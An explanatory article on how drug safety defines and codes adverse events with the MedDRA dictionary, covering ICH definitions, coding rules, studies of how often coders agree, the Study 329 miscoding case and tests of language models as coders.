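# Coding dictionaries for harm: how drug safety classifies adverse events, and whether AI incident reporting could do the same

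## How drug safety defines and reports a harm

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, much of it after they go on sale. Clinical trials are too small and too short to expose every rare or slow harm, so regulators and drug companies also collect reports from doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a medicine has hurt someone. They receive millions of these reports, written in the reporters' own words. To count and compare them, safety staff translate those words into terms from a coding dictionary, which is a controlled, numbered list arranged in a hierarchy. The standard dictionary in international drug regulation is MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities. Organisations that collect reports of AI incidents, meaning events that link an AI system to harm, have a similar mass of free text to sort but have been doing it for much less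 time.

One report illustrates the difficulty. A 22-year-old woman taking the antidepressant sertraline told KILEN, a Swedish consumer association, that she had lost contact with her feelings: "I became like a zombie who was completely indifferent to everything." *Experiences from consumer reports on psychiatric adverse drug reactions with antidepressant medication*, a study of such reports, treats hers as a case of emotional blunting, and the rest of her report supports that reading.

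Many patients write only that they "felt like a zombie" on a new medicine, which could mean sleepiness or a loss of feeling. *Antipsychotic treatment experiences of people with bipolar I disorder*, an online survey of 195 patients, offered "zombie" as a separate answer from both. Of those patients, 137 reported feeling like a zombie, 165 felt drowsy or tired, and 157 felt a lack of emotion. At least 99 must have reported both the zombie feeling and the lack of emotion, so the two overlap heavily, and the survey doesn't show what the word added. The medicine is also not the only possible cause. Gert (2025), in *Intentional Non-Adherence in Schizophrenia*, writes from experience that an onlooker can mistake sedation from antipsychotic drugs for the withdrawal and lack of motivation caused by the illness. It is just as easy to imagine an onlooker mistaking those symptoms for sedation.

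### The four definitions

Drug regulators do not expect the reporter to settle any of this. They work from a few broad definitions agreed in the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where experts from regulators and industry write common guidelines. The current guideline for medicines already on sale is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which replaced a 2003 version and took effect in the European Union on 18 March 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same definitions that month in *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026), as non-binding guidance.

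Both editions define an adverse event as any "untoward medical occurrence" after a patient has received a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it. The event can be a symptom, a disease or an abnormal laboratory result. The woman's indifference is therefore an adverse event, and a leg she broke while skiing after taking the medicine would be one too.

The definition is this wide because a single case is seldom enough to show the cause. The evidence comes from comparing many cases, which is possible only if someone has recorded them. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) describes how trials lose information when the investigator interprets what the patient says and leaves some of it out, which may happen especially if the investigator believes the drug is not to blame. The wide definition postpones the question of cause until there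 is more than one case to examine, but as a result the files also contain many coincidences.

An adverse reaction is a "noxious and unintended response" to a medicine, where a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility. When someone sends in a report unprompted, regulators presume a suspected causal link, even if the reporter gives no opinion about cause. If a company solicited the report, for instance through a patient support programme, either the reporter or the company must first judge a causal link reasonably possible. For marketed medicines, an older ICH definition, reproduced in ACRP's glossary entry for clinical researchers, *Adverse Drug Reaction (ADR)*, covered only reactions at "doses normally used in humans". The current definition has no such limit.

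A serious event or reaction is one that meets at least one item on a fixed list:

- death
- a threat to life at the time of the event (an event that might have killed had it been worse does not count)
- admission to hospital, or a longer stay there
- persistent or significant disability
- a birth defect
- an "important medical event", which in medical judgement may endanger the patient or call for treatment to prevent one of the other outcomes

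The last criterion leaves room for judgement. ICH's examples include convulsions that do not lead to a hospital stay and the development of drug dependency. A severe event is an intense one, and it need not be serious. A violent headache that passes in an hour is severe but usually not serious. The woman's words alone meet none of the first five criteria, though a reviewer might class her case as serious under the sixth. The study of KILEN's reports cites official Swedish figures for 2011, in which almost half of 597 reports from the public counted as serious.

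A reaction is unexpected if the product label does not include it, or if its nature, severity or specificity does not match the label's description. A company that is unsure must treat the reaction as unexpected. A death from a labelled reaction is also unexpected unless the label lists death as a possible outcome of that reaction. Labels differ between countries and change over time, so the same reaction can be unexpected in one place and expected in another.

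If a case is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the regulator as soon as possible and within 15 calendar days. Local rules set the timing for other cases. ICH also has a separate class of "other observations", such as overdose, off-label use and lack of effect. Companies record these, but if no adverse event occurred, they have to report them only where local rules require it. The class also includes near misses, such as a dispensing error that a nurse catches before the patient takes the tablet.

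### From a patient's words to a changed label

Suppose the woman on sertraline tells her doctor, who passes her account to the manufacturer. The manufacturer turns it into a case report, the record of one patient's suspected reaction. A coder chooses the MedDRA term or terms that represent her words, and the manufacturer sends the report to a regulator's database. Analysts search the database for signals. A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a product and an event and that deserves investigation. Experts then read the cases behind the signal and judge how likely the medicine is to have caused the event, often on a graded scale. If they find the link convincing, the regulator has the manufacturer add the reaction to the product label.

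To enter this path, a case report must have four things: an adverse event (or one of the other observations), a suspect medicine, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. The 15-day clock starts when anyone working for the company has all four. "Identifiable" means only that a real person exists, and an age or a set of initials is enough for the patient. A username on a website is not enough. Nor is a statement that twenty patients fell ill, because it doesn't describe any particular patient.

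The guideline also requires the case report to keep the verbatim, which is the reporter's own words or an accurate translation of them. Coding deliberately discards detail. In *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries*, FDA staff give the example of "L hip pain", "painful right hip" and "hip pain w walking", which are all coded as *Pain in hip*. This helps with counting, but the lost detail can matter more when the language is vaguer. For *Validating a Framework for Coding Patient-Reported Health Information*, Brajovic, Blaser and colleagues (2018) had an FDA expert check the codes that PatientsLikeMe, an online patient network, had given to its members' entries. The expert accepted the codes even for "zombie mommy" and "just didn't feel right", but the study also warns that MedDRA terms do not necessarily reflect a patient's whole experience. Readers of public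 databases mostly see the coded term. The TGA's *Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA)* explains that the Australian regulator assigns codes before a report enters its database and describes each event there by its MedDRA preferred term. At the preferred-term level of the dictionary, each term stands for one medical concept.

Companies in the European Union also arrange the side effects on a drug's label under MedDRA's broadest classes, which the European Medicines Agency's *Appendix II to the QRD templates for human medicinal products* (2026) lists in every official EU language. They may need to merge several terms to do this. Under labelling guidance that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025) presented in a webinar, companies group sedation, somnolence and drowsiness as one reaction, because counting them separately can hide a large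 effect. Once a reaction is on the label, further reports of it normally count as expected, and the 15-day rule may no longer apply.

### The institutions

ICH owns MedDRA, but a contractor, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), revises and distributes it under an ICH committee. In *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19*, three MSSO staff members, O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), attribute the dictionary's standing to its adoption by the European, Japanese and American authorities.

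The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs EudraVigilance, the EU's database of case reports. The EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* describes the collection and analysis of these reports as one of the pillars of the EU's safety monitoring. In the United States, the FDA kept its drug reports in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) until 11 March 2026, when it moved the data to a new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). AEMS is meant to bring together reports on everything the FDA regulates, from vaccines and devices to tobacco and cosmetics. Most published research on American drug reports still refers to FAERS.

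Worldwide collection of reports is older than any of these arrangements. The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, according to WHO's *Regulation and Prequalification*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, a non-profit foundation in Sweden founded in 1978, now runs the programme for more than 180 countries and regions. It also maintains the programme's database, VigiBase, which held over 40 million case reports by the end of 2024, according to *VigiBase*, a published profile of the database.

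### The dictionaries before MedDRA

For most of that history, drug safety had no common vocabulary. The MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024) describes dictionaries that differed by region. European organisations mostly combined the WHO's Adverse Reaction Terminology (WHO-ART) with the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). Americans usually paired a modified ICD-9 with COSTART, the FDA's own list of reaction terms, and Japan had its own versions of the international lists. These dictionaries had too few specific terms and too few hierarchical levels for searching, and companies with enough resources built their own.

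A company might have coded a medicine's trials in ICD and its later reports in WHO-ART or COSTART, then converted everything again for a regulator elsewhere. Each conversion caused delay and some distortion. ICH took up the problem in October 1994. Its working group started from a terminology that the British regulator already had and agreed a usable version in July 1997. The MSSO made the first release in March 1999.

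Changing the dictionary changed the results. Schroll and colleagues review a 1997 study that coded the adverse events of one trial twice, once with MedDRA and once with COSTART. MedDRA gave an exact or acceptable match for 90% of the descriptions and COSTART for 62%, though the comparison slightly favors MedDRA because its makers had imported all of COSTART. More importantly, the coders used 267 different codes in MedDRA and 169 in COSTART, and the list of the ten most common adverse events changed substantially, even though the underlying events were the same.

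### What stays fixed and what changes

Drug safety relies on settled, broad definitions of harm as well as a dictionary, which is a very long list of terms. The definitions determine which occurrences people must record and how quickly a company must report them. Analysts use the dictionary to determine which reports to count together.

The criteria for seriousness, the first layer, come from an earlier ICH guideline, E2A, which the FDA issued in March 1995, and the 2025 revision kept them. By then, however, the sources of reports had changed. *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data*, the FDA's web page for the new guidance, presents it as a clarification for newer sources such as market research and patient support programmes.

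MedDRA, by contrast, changes twice a year and can change sooner in an emergency. The regular release of 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, and O'Hare and colleagues report that the MSSO added 68 in a special release that April. The definition of an adverse event did not need to change, because a patient who died of the new disease while taking a medicine already counted as having had a serious adverse event. But until April, coders had no exact term for the disease, and analysts could not retrieve such cases by its name.

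The MSSO deliberately leaves words for severity out of MedDRA unless they are part of the medical concept. It also leaves out words for frequency and for the patient's age or sex. Two patients can therefore have the same code for nausea even if only one of them went to hospital. A separate entry in the case report records that this patient's case was serious.

The separation is weakest for the term "unexpected", because its definition refers to the wording of a label. Schroll and colleagues describe a 1998 study in which researchers coded 204 reports on two marketed drugs in both WHO-ART and MedDRA. In 32 of them (16%) the two terms differed in medical meaning, and in 13 the WHO-ART term was on the product label but the MedDRA term was not. A company that only matched codes against labels would have called those 13 reactions expected under WHO-ART and unexpected under MedDRA, and the switch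 to MedDRA would have brought any serious cases among them under the 15-day rule.

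## The structure of the MedDRA dictionary

Results changed when companies moved from older dictionaries to MedDRA because each dictionary splits and groups medical events differently. MedDRA has a five-level hierarchy. A coder normally works only at the bottom, choosing the lowest level term closest to the reporter's words. The MSSO has already linked each of these terms to the groupings above it, so the groupings follow automatically.

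Take a patient on an antiviral drug who reports that COVID-19 came back a few days after recovery. The coder can choose *COVID-19 rebound*, one of the new terms in ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022). This is its path through the hierarchy, with the number of terms at each level:

| Level | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System Organ Class | 27 | Infections and infestations |
| High level group term | 337 | Viral infectious disorders |
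| High level term | 1,737 | Coronavirus infections |
| Preferred term | 26,180 | COVID-19 |
| Lowest level term | 78,283 current, 9,309 non-current | COVID-19 rebound |

The counts come from the US National Library of Medicine (NLM) and most likely describe version 26.1 of September 2023. The lower levels have grown since then, but the upper ones barely change. According to the newsletter RegIntelHub, version 29.0 of March 2026 added one high level term, merged another, and added no classes or group terms.

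Many lowest level terms are synonyms of their preferred term. *Joint inflammation*, for example, belongs to the preferred term *Arthritis*. Others are narrower, such as *Bruising of face* and *Bruising of leg*, which both belong to *Contusion*. Analysts mostly count preferred terms, so a count of contusions doesn't show where the bruises were, though anyone with the full data can check the lowest level terms. Each preferred term also appears as an identical lowest level term so that coders can select it.

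The two middle levels group preferred terms by anatomy, pathology, physiology, cause or function. The MedDRA MSSO intends them for searching and presenting data and tells users not to code with them. Researchers sometimes code with them anyway when they have no better option. *Harmonisation of large-scale, heterogeneous individual participant adverse event data from randomised trials* (2022) reports pooling nearly 1.2 million adverse events from 28 statin trials, many of them originally coded in other dictionaries. The researchers coded 99% of the events to a lowest level term and nearly all the rest to a high level term.

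### Several classes, one of them primary

Some of the 27 System Organ Classes group terms by body part (*Gastrointestinal disorders*), some by cause (*Infections and infestations*), and some by purpose (*Surgical and medical procedures*). Pneumonia is both an infection and a lung disease, so it belongs to two classes. A preferred term can belong to as many classes as are appropriate, with a single route up the hierarchy to each. The MSSO calls this property multiaxiality.

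Because MedDRA is multiaxial, a preferred term can appear in more than one class, and a table covering all the classes could count it more than once. In version 25.1, the preferred terms listed under the 27 classes add up to 39,647, although the dictionary contained only 25,592. To prevent double counting, the MSSO makes one class primary for each preferred term and treats any others as secondary. A summary of all classes counts the term only in its primary class, while a search within one class can also use the secondary links. *Vascular disorders* contained 1,849 preferred terms but was the primary class for only 342 of them, so the vascular row of a standard summary table covers fewer than a fifth of the terms in that class.

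The primary class of a disease or symptom is normally the one for the part of the body where it appears. Birth defects, tumours and infections are exceptions, and each has its own primary class. If a term belongs to more than one of these three groups, birth defects take priority over tumours, and tumours over infections. A congenital teratoma, a tumour present at birth, counts first as a birth defect. Cysts and polyps are still classed by body part. MedDRA's developers made the exceptions to help find signals, for example by having routine tables show all the cancers together instead of separately by organ.

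A hypothetical trial of an inhaled drug, with 30 reports of pneumonia, 20 of cough and 6 of lung cancer, shows how this affects a table.

| System Organ Class | By MedDRA's primary class | By body part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Infections and infestations | 30 | 0 |
| Neoplasms benign, malignant and unspecified | 6 | 0 |
| Respiratory, thoracic and mediastinal disorders | 20 | 56 |

Both columns contain the same events, but a reader of the first might worry mainly about infection, while a reader of the second would think the drug harms the lungs.

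The more useful arrangement depends on the trial. Schroll and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Journot and colleagues, working on an HIV trial, found that MedDRA's primary classes did not suit the trial's aims. They devised a five-step method for choosing more suitable classes and changed 23% of the primary classes. Schroll and colleagues take this as evidence that the hierarchy is subjective. It is evidence that one default cannot suit every study, but it doesn't show that the MSSO chose badly. Users cannot alter MedDRA itself, so the new classes applied only to the team's own analysis. They would have made its tables harder to compare with those of other trials.

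Secondary links can solve much of this problem, because they let an analyst find all the lung events whatever their primary class. But people may not use them much. When the MSSO surveyed 29 users in 2006, only 12 replied, and most of those relied on the primary path for analysis as well as reporting, though the sample is tiny and old. Software can also lose the links. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) describes a program that stores only one path for each preferred term, so when a term has several, it keeps the last one loaded, which may not be the primary one.

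Some terms have no secondary links. Every term in *Investigations*, the class for test results, appears only in that class, which in version 25.1 held 6,156 preferred terms, almost a quarter of the dictionary. If a doctor reports "high blood sugar" as a laboratory result, the code may be *Blood glucose increased*, under *Investigations*, but if the doctor reports hyperglycaemia, which means the same thing, the code is under *Metabolism and nutrition disorders*. CIOMS's *MLG Webinar Slides* (2025) acknowledge that very similar concepts can have separate preferred terms in different parts of MedDRA, which helps with precise coding but can make communication less clear. An analyst who wants every case of high blood sugar has to collect the terms from both classes, often with a standard query, which is a ready-made list of preferred terms for one condition.

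### Codes and non-current terms

Every MedDRA term has an eight-digit code. The developers numbered the original terms alphabetically, starting at 10000001, and each new term gets the next number. The digits have no meaning of their own. For example, *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) looked for dosing errors under two high level group terms, *Overdoses and underdoses NEC* (10079145; NEC stands for "not elsewhere classified") and *Medication errors and other product use errors and issues* (10079159), and neither code indicates the term's level or class.

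MedDRA codes do not indicate a term's class, so they are less convenient for a human reader than codes such as those in ICD-10, the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, where an initial J indicates a respiratory disease. However, the dictionary is easier to revise because the MSSO can move a term to a different class without changing its code, and the codes in old reports still identify the right term.

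When a lowest level term is outdated, vague, ambiguous or misspelled, the MSSO marks it as non-current instead of deleting it. Coding software can then stop people from choosing the term for new reports, while analysts can still retrieve the reports that already have it. About one in nine of the lowest level terms in NLM's count is non-current. Only lowest level terms have this flag, according to the file layouts in NLM's *MDR (MedDRA)*. The MSSO can take a preferred term out of use by demoting it to a lowest level term.

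Many non-current terms came from the older dictionaries. Keeping them preserves the history of the data, including its mistakes. For example, *Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea* breaks MedDRA's rule that a term should represent a single concept. Because a lowest level term can have only one parent, the MSSO linked it to *Vomiting*. An analyst who searches for the preferred term *Diarrhoea* will therefore miss any report coded only with the old term.

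### Details recorded elsewhere

MedDRA excludes severity, frequency and patient details from its terms to keep the dictionary to a manageable size. Three degrees of severity alone would turn 26,000 preferred terms into 78,000. One exception is intellectual disability, where the terms do include severity. MedDRA also excludes exact laboratory values, so it has terms for a high or low result but none for a serum sodium of 141.

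These details go into other fields of the record. *Comparative Analysis of L-Carnitine and Coenzyme Q10 Adverse Reaction Reports*, a study of EudraVigilance's public data, obtained each patient's age and sex and the type of reporter alongside the coded reactions. The statin researchers likewise kept patient characteristics and laboratory results in separate tables from adverse events. Frequency, however, is not a fact about one patient, so it has to be calculated from many records and the number of people who took the medicine.

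Writing these details into the name of the event causes problems. *CTG-DB* (2026), a project that converts ClinicalTrials.gov results into MedDRA terms, found entries such as "Nausea G1", where G1 means grade 1. The conversion merges such variants into one preferred term. This is correct for counting nausea, but the grade is lost unless someone also saves it in a separate field.

In cancer trials the grade usually comes from the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), a severity scale that the US National Cancer Institute maintains. Its current version, 6.0, dates from 2025. The general scale has five grades:

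- Grade 1: mild, with slight symptoms or none, and no need for treatment
- Grade 2: moderate, with some limits on activities such as shopping or cooking
- Grade 3: severe but not immediately life-threatening, often with a need for hospital care or limits on washing, dressing and eating
- Grade 4: life-threatening, with a need for urgent treatment
- Grade 5: death

CTCAE then defines the grades for each event. In version 5.0, which older trials may still use, a patient with grade 1 nausea has lost some appetite but eats as usual. At grade 2 the patient eats less, without significant weight loss or dehydration. At grade 3 the patient cannot take in enough food or fluid and needs tube feeding, intravenous nutrition or a hospital stay. Nausea has no grade 4 or 5. A high-grade event is not always a serious one. For example, a very low white blood cell count can reach grade 4 on the number alone,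 even if the patient feels well and stays at home.

CTCAE takes its event names from MedDRA, so a trial can record the term and the grade together. But CTCAE covers only about 800 events. Writing and maintaining several clinical definitions for each of MedDRA's 26,000 preferred terms would be an enormous job, and most of those events are too rare to justify it.

### Why MedDRA is not an ontology

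In computer science, an ontology is a set of concepts with explicit relations and, ideally, logical definitions. If an ontology defines viral pneumonia as an inflammation located in the lung and caused by a virus, software can infer that it is both a lung disease and a viral disease. MedDRA does not support this kind of reasoning. A person placed pneumonia in the respiratory class, and the link does not record whether they did so because of anatomy, cause or something else.

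MedDRA contains few definitions. The MSSO's guide has an appendix of concept descriptions, but in the files that users load into their systems, the record for a preferred term has only its name, code and primary class. Standard queries are the exception, with records that include a description and inclusion criteria. For everything else, the meaning of a term depends on its name, its position in the hierarchy and the reader's medical knowledge.

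The levels are also uneven. In version 25.1, the class for tumours had 201 high level terms and the class for immune disorders had 26. The MSSO acknowledges that MedDRA is not a taxonomy and that its rules have exceptions, because it has to reflect medical practice in different countries. *SIDEKICK* (2026), a database of drug effects and uses, argues that MedDRA cannot link symptoms to their underlying mechanisms because it groups terms by what users expect to retrieve together, not by shared biology. This limits researchers who want to infer why a drug causes a reaction, but it matters less for MedDRA's purpose, which is to help regulators find and count reports.

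SNOMED CT, a terminology for electronic health records, is much closer to an ontology than MedDRA is. It defines many of its concepts through relations such as the site of a disease, the change in the tissue and the cause, and software uses those definitions to place concepts in the hierarchy. By NLM's count, only 38.6% of MedDRA's concepts also occur in the US edition of SNOMED CT, so a hospital that records a reaction in SNOMED CT needs a translation before it can send a MedDRA-coded report. SNOMED International, which runs SNOMED CT, built maps in both directions with the MSSO, regulators and companies, and released the latest version in 2026 (Atkinson, *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package PRODUCTION release available*, 2026). The maps cover only part of MedDRA. In preparing them, staff checked whether just under 7,500 terms fell within SNOMED CT's scope and added about 100 new concepts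 to SNOMED CT as a result (SNOMED International, *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package Release Notes*, 2025).

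## Turning a report into a code

A map from SNOMED CT to MedDRA is useful only after someone has coded the patient's words in SNOMED CT. Most case reports begin as free text, and in the United States the person who codes them usually works for the manufacturer. Brajovic and colleagues explain that the FDA reviews a sample of the codes companies submit, and that its own staff code the reports patients and health professionals send it directly.

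### The steps

The coder first reads the whole report and identifies everything in it that needs a code. In FAERS this includes diagnoses, symptoms that no diagnosis explains, medication errors and product faults.

Next the coder asks the reporter about anything unclear, because the answer can change the code. One member of PatientsLikeMe, the online patient network, wrote "shocked by electricity house". The network's staff coded this as *Tonic-clonic seizures* because the member had explained in private messages that the phrase meant seizures. A coder who saw only those four words might have recorded an electric shock. Likewise, if a patient writes only "felt like a zombie", the coder should ask what that means.

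The search is partly automatic. Oracle's *Code an adverse event term*, a set of instructions for users of a safety database, tells the coder to type the event exactly as the reporter described it. The software looks for a matching term. If it finds none, it opens a MedDRA browser, where the coder can try part of a word, a different expression or a synonym from the company's list. The coder then accepts a lowest level term, and the original description stays in its own field.

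Many reports need more than one term. The entries that an FDA expert reviewed for the PatientsLikeMe study show what can go wrong:

| Patient's words | PatientsLikeMe's code | FDA expert's view |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain and nausea and vomiting | *Vomiting*; *Back pain* | Nausea is missing |
| Stumbling, falling and tripping, with slow thinking and failing memory | *Memory disturbance*; *Slowed thinking*; *Muscular incoordination* | Falls are missing, and they matter for safety |
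| Rash on chest & neck | *Skin rash*; *Neck rash* | Acceptable, but the FDA would use *Rash* once |
| Drop foot from surgery | *Foot drop* | Acceptable, but *Peroneal nerve palsy postoperative* is more specific |
| Irrational emotions | *Mixed disturbance of conduct and emotions* | Wrong; *Emotional disorder* is better |

The coder has to split a phrase that contains several events, but doesn't have to split a single event that occurs in two places. Sometimes one term covers both the event and its circumstances, as with the foot drop after surgery. The last row shows a different kind of mistake. *Mixed disturbance of conduct and emotions* looks reasonable, but it belongs to the preferred term *Antisocial behaviour*. The staff at PatientsLikeMe probably missed this because their software displayed only the lowest level term, so a coder also needs to check the preferred term.

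### The rules for choosing a term

ICH publishes a guide for coders, *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*. It was already 45 pages long in 2011, and Schroll and colleagues remarked that a physician could no longer code without special training. Coders need rules because the dictionary often has several plausible terms for the same complaint. Insomnia, for instance, could be coded as any of 11 preferred terms.

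Xue, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *AskGLP1*, condensed the general principles of the guide's 2026 edition into instructions for a language model that codes patients' posts about weight-loss drugs. Apart from some points specific to their project, the instructions come down to four rules:

- Code what the reporter reported, without adding or inferring anything. In particular, "a symptom is not a diagnosis".
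- Choose the most specific term that the report fully supports.
- If several terms have the right meaning, choose the one closest to the reporter's words.
- Match the meaning of the report and not just its vocabulary.

The rule against inferring a diagnosis applies even when the coder is a doctor and the diagnosis looks obvious, because the coder has not examined the patient. An analyst can still look for combinations of recorded symptoms that suggest a disease. But if the coder records a guess as a diagnosis, the analyst will count it along with diagnoses made by doctors who examined their patients, and will discover the difference only by going back to the verbatim.

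Some of the guide's more specific rules also discard information. The 2011 edition recommended coding a chlamydial respiratory infection as *Chlamydial infection*. Schroll and colleagues point out that the term then covers both respiratory and urogenital infections, which doctors need to distinguish.

### Three hard cases

If a report contains only the word "congestion", the patient may have a blocked nose, fluid in the lungs or a liver swollen with blood. These conditions differ greatly in danger, and the liver condition belongs to a different System Organ Class from the other two. A blocked nose is by far the most common, but under the rule against inference the coder shouldn't assume it. The coder should ask the reporter and, if no answer comes, choose a general term that doesn't name a body site. The resulting code is not false, but it is nearly useless for analysis.

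A second report describes a heart attack with chest pain, sweating and a rash. Schroll and colleagues describe two strategies for coding a diagnosis reported with symptoms. The coder can record the diagnosis and every symptom, or the diagnosis and only the symptoms that aren't part of it. Under the second strategy, the coder would record the heart attack and the rash, because a rash is not a symptom of a heart attack. Either strategy is defensible, but if a company switches between them, chest pain will appear more common in some of its trials than in others. If the report had mentioned only chest pain and sweating, the coder would have recorded those two symptoms and not a heart attack.

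The hardest case is a patient who "cut her own wrist", with no reason given. According to Schroll and colleagues, coders using the 2011 edition were to record a self-inflicted laceration, and to record a suicide attempt only if the verbatim clearly stated that the purpose was suicide. They were also to code an intentional overdose as an overdose, not as a suicide attempt. The general principles of the 2026 edition, as Xue and colleagues summarise them, lead to the same result when the reporter states no intent, because a code for attempted suicide would add an intent that nobody reported.

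Schroll and colleagues object that these recommendations make suicide attempts much harder to detect in drug trials. The objection is serious because some of these patients did mean to die, and an investigator may have failed to ask about their intent or record it. An analyst who counts only the term for suicide attempts will miss all of them.

But people also cut themselves without wanting to die, and some take too many tablets to sleep or to stop pain. If coders had to guess the intent, their guesses would differ, and a coder's opinion of the drug might influence the guess. The rule keeps the coding consistent and leaves intent to someone who can read the full case.

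That only works if the analyst searches widely enough. Forbes's *Self harm*, a list of SNOMED CT codes for research on health records, defines self-harm as intentional self-injury or self-poisoning "regardless of motivation". The list also includes hangings, shootings and falls where the intent is undetermined. A search like this finds more of the real cases but also includes some accidents. Some classifications of self-directed violence have a separate category for acts of undetermined intent, so readers can at least see how many cases are in doubt.

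### How often coders agree

Researchers have rarely tested how consistently people apply these rules. When Schroll and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2012, they found only one study that compared coders with each other. In that study, by Toneatti and colleagues (2005), two experienced coders who were new to MedDRA independently coded 260 adverse events from a clinical trial. They chose different preferred terms for 32 (12%). Higher in the hierarchy, they differed on only about 5%, so many of the disagreements were between related terms.

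A medical committee then checked the codes. In 8% of the cases, the coders had found the choice easy but the committee judged the code inaccurate. When the study grew to 1,640 events, about 10% of the codes were inaccurate.

Errors of this kind tend to hide harms. Suppose a drug causes dizziness, and coders record some cases under other terms, regardless of which treatment the patient received. The drug group loses more cases than the placebo group because it had more to begin with, so the difference between the groups shrinks. In a small trial, this could make a real effect look like chance.

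*Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA®* (2025) reports a much less reassuring result from a survey of 26 pharmacovigilance officers in Norway, 79% of those eligible. The researchers picked 11 ambiguous reports from the Norwegian registry and, with the help of a MedDRA trainer, agreed on a standard set of terms for each. Only 36% of the officers' answers matched the standard exactly. In 30% the officer had replaced one of the standard terms with a different one, in 18% a term was missing, and in 6% there was an unnecessary term. How difficult the officers found a task did not predict how well they did on it, so a coder's doubt is a poor guide to which codes need a second look.

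Eight of the officers later discussed their choices in focus groups. They had replaced terms because they struggled to turn lay language into medical language, to find the right English for a Norwegian expression, or to fit a complicated description into the available terms. The omissions are more worrying because some came from reasoning about causes and pharmacology, which suggests that officers left out events they could explain in some other way. The definition of an adverse event is meant to be broad so that this judgement is made later.

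At the other extreme, the FDA expert in the PatientsLikeMe study judged the coding appropriate for 3,140 of 3,234 items, or 97%. Of the other 94, 45 were judged incorrect, 38 were missing a concept, and 11 needed a term from a newer version of MedDRA. The researchers excluded another 95 items that the expert could not assess without seeing the patient's messages. Even if all 95 were wrong, the figure would fall only to 94%.

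Coders were right 97% of the time in the PatientsLikeMe study but 36% of the time in the Norwegian one, partly because the Norwegian researchers deliberately chose difficult reports, while the PatientsLikeMe items were mostly short entries such as "balance problems". The Norwegian scoring was also much stricter, since an answer had to contain every standard term and nothing else. If a coder has a 90% chance of choosing each term correctly, and the errors are independent, the chance of coding a three-term report entirely correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. At 70% per term, it is 34%. *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, a study of 100 hospital letters coded in SNOMED CT, also found that both clinicians and software did notably better when there was only one diagnosis to code.

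The third difference is that the FDA expert was reviewing codes that someone else had already chosen. For the foot that dropped after surgery, the expert would have preferred a different term but accepted *Foot drop*, so the item counted as appropriate. In Toneatti's study, the same pair of choices would have counted as a disagreement.

The 97% is therefore a reasonable estimate of how often a trained team produces an acceptable code for a simple entry, and the 36% shows how rarely coders produce the same full set of codes for a difficult one. Neither figure is an error rate for drug safety as a whole. Toneatti's 12% is probably closest to the disagreement on ordinary trial data, but it is two decades old and comes from two people who were new to the dictionary.

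Even perfectly consistent coders would produce inconsistent data, because reporters describe the same disease differently. *Analysis of interstitial lung disease in pharmacovigilance databases* found that patients tend to report broad terms such as "pneumonitis", while health professionals use more precise ones. For the heart drug amiodarone, people outside the health professions used "pulmonary fibrosis" more often, possibly because the patient leaflet contains those words. A coder who follows the guide will preserve these differences, and an analyst may mistake them for differences between diseases.

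### When the sponsor codes its own harms

None of the coders in these studies worked for the company whose drug they were coding. In a commercial trial, they usually do.

The best-known abuse of this position is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents with depression, sponsored by SmithKline Beecham (now part of GSK). The report published in 2001 described the drug as "generally well tolerated", but Schroll and colleagues recount that the paroxetine group had an excess of "emotional lability", which ordinarily means rapid changes of mood. When the FDA and independent experts examined the trial, they found that the coders had used this term only for patients with suicidal tendencies. The coders had put other suicidal patients under aggression or "exacerbation of depression".

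The coding hid the problem by giving the suicidal events a much milder name and by dividing them among several terms, which made each count smaller. A doctor who read the published table could not detect either. The miscoding appeared deliberate to Schroll and colleagues.

The trial predates MedDRA's first release in 1999, so it does not show that MedDRA lacked a suitable term. A better dictionary would probably not have helped, because the failure was in the choice of terms. The present rules make such a choice easier to challenge. If a report describes suicidal behaviour and the code is a mood term, anyone who can compare the two will see that they do not match. But readers of a journal article normally see only the codes, so catching a mismatch depends on a regulator that has access to the reporter's original words and checks them. In the case of antidepressants, the FDA eventually had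 outside experts reclassify the possible suicidal events.

### Coding with language models

Simple text matching leaves many descriptions of adverse events without a code. *CTG-DB*, a project that converts published trial results into MedDRA, compared about 138,000 distinct descriptions with the dictionary. Only 18% matched a term exactly. Approximate matching, which tolerates differences in spelling and word order, found a term for another 41%. The remaining 41% had no match, even though the descriptions came from organised trials and not from patients' posts.

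Language models do much better, but the headline figures should be read with care. *Task as Context Prompting for Accurate Medical Symptom Coding* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 487 reports from the US vaccine safety database. With the paper's best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo reached a precision of 0.999 (the share of its codes that were correct) and a recall of 0.998 (the share of the correct codes that it found).

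The model achieved these near-perfect scores without having to choose terms from the whole dictionary, which is the hardest part of coding. He and colleagues gave it the MedDRA terms already attached to each report, and it had to find the words in the report that corresponded to each term. Even so, the result depended on the prompt. When the researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo to list all the symptoms first and then match them to the terms, its precision fell to 0.887. Some models also did worse on rare symptoms, though the test set for those contained only 22 reports.

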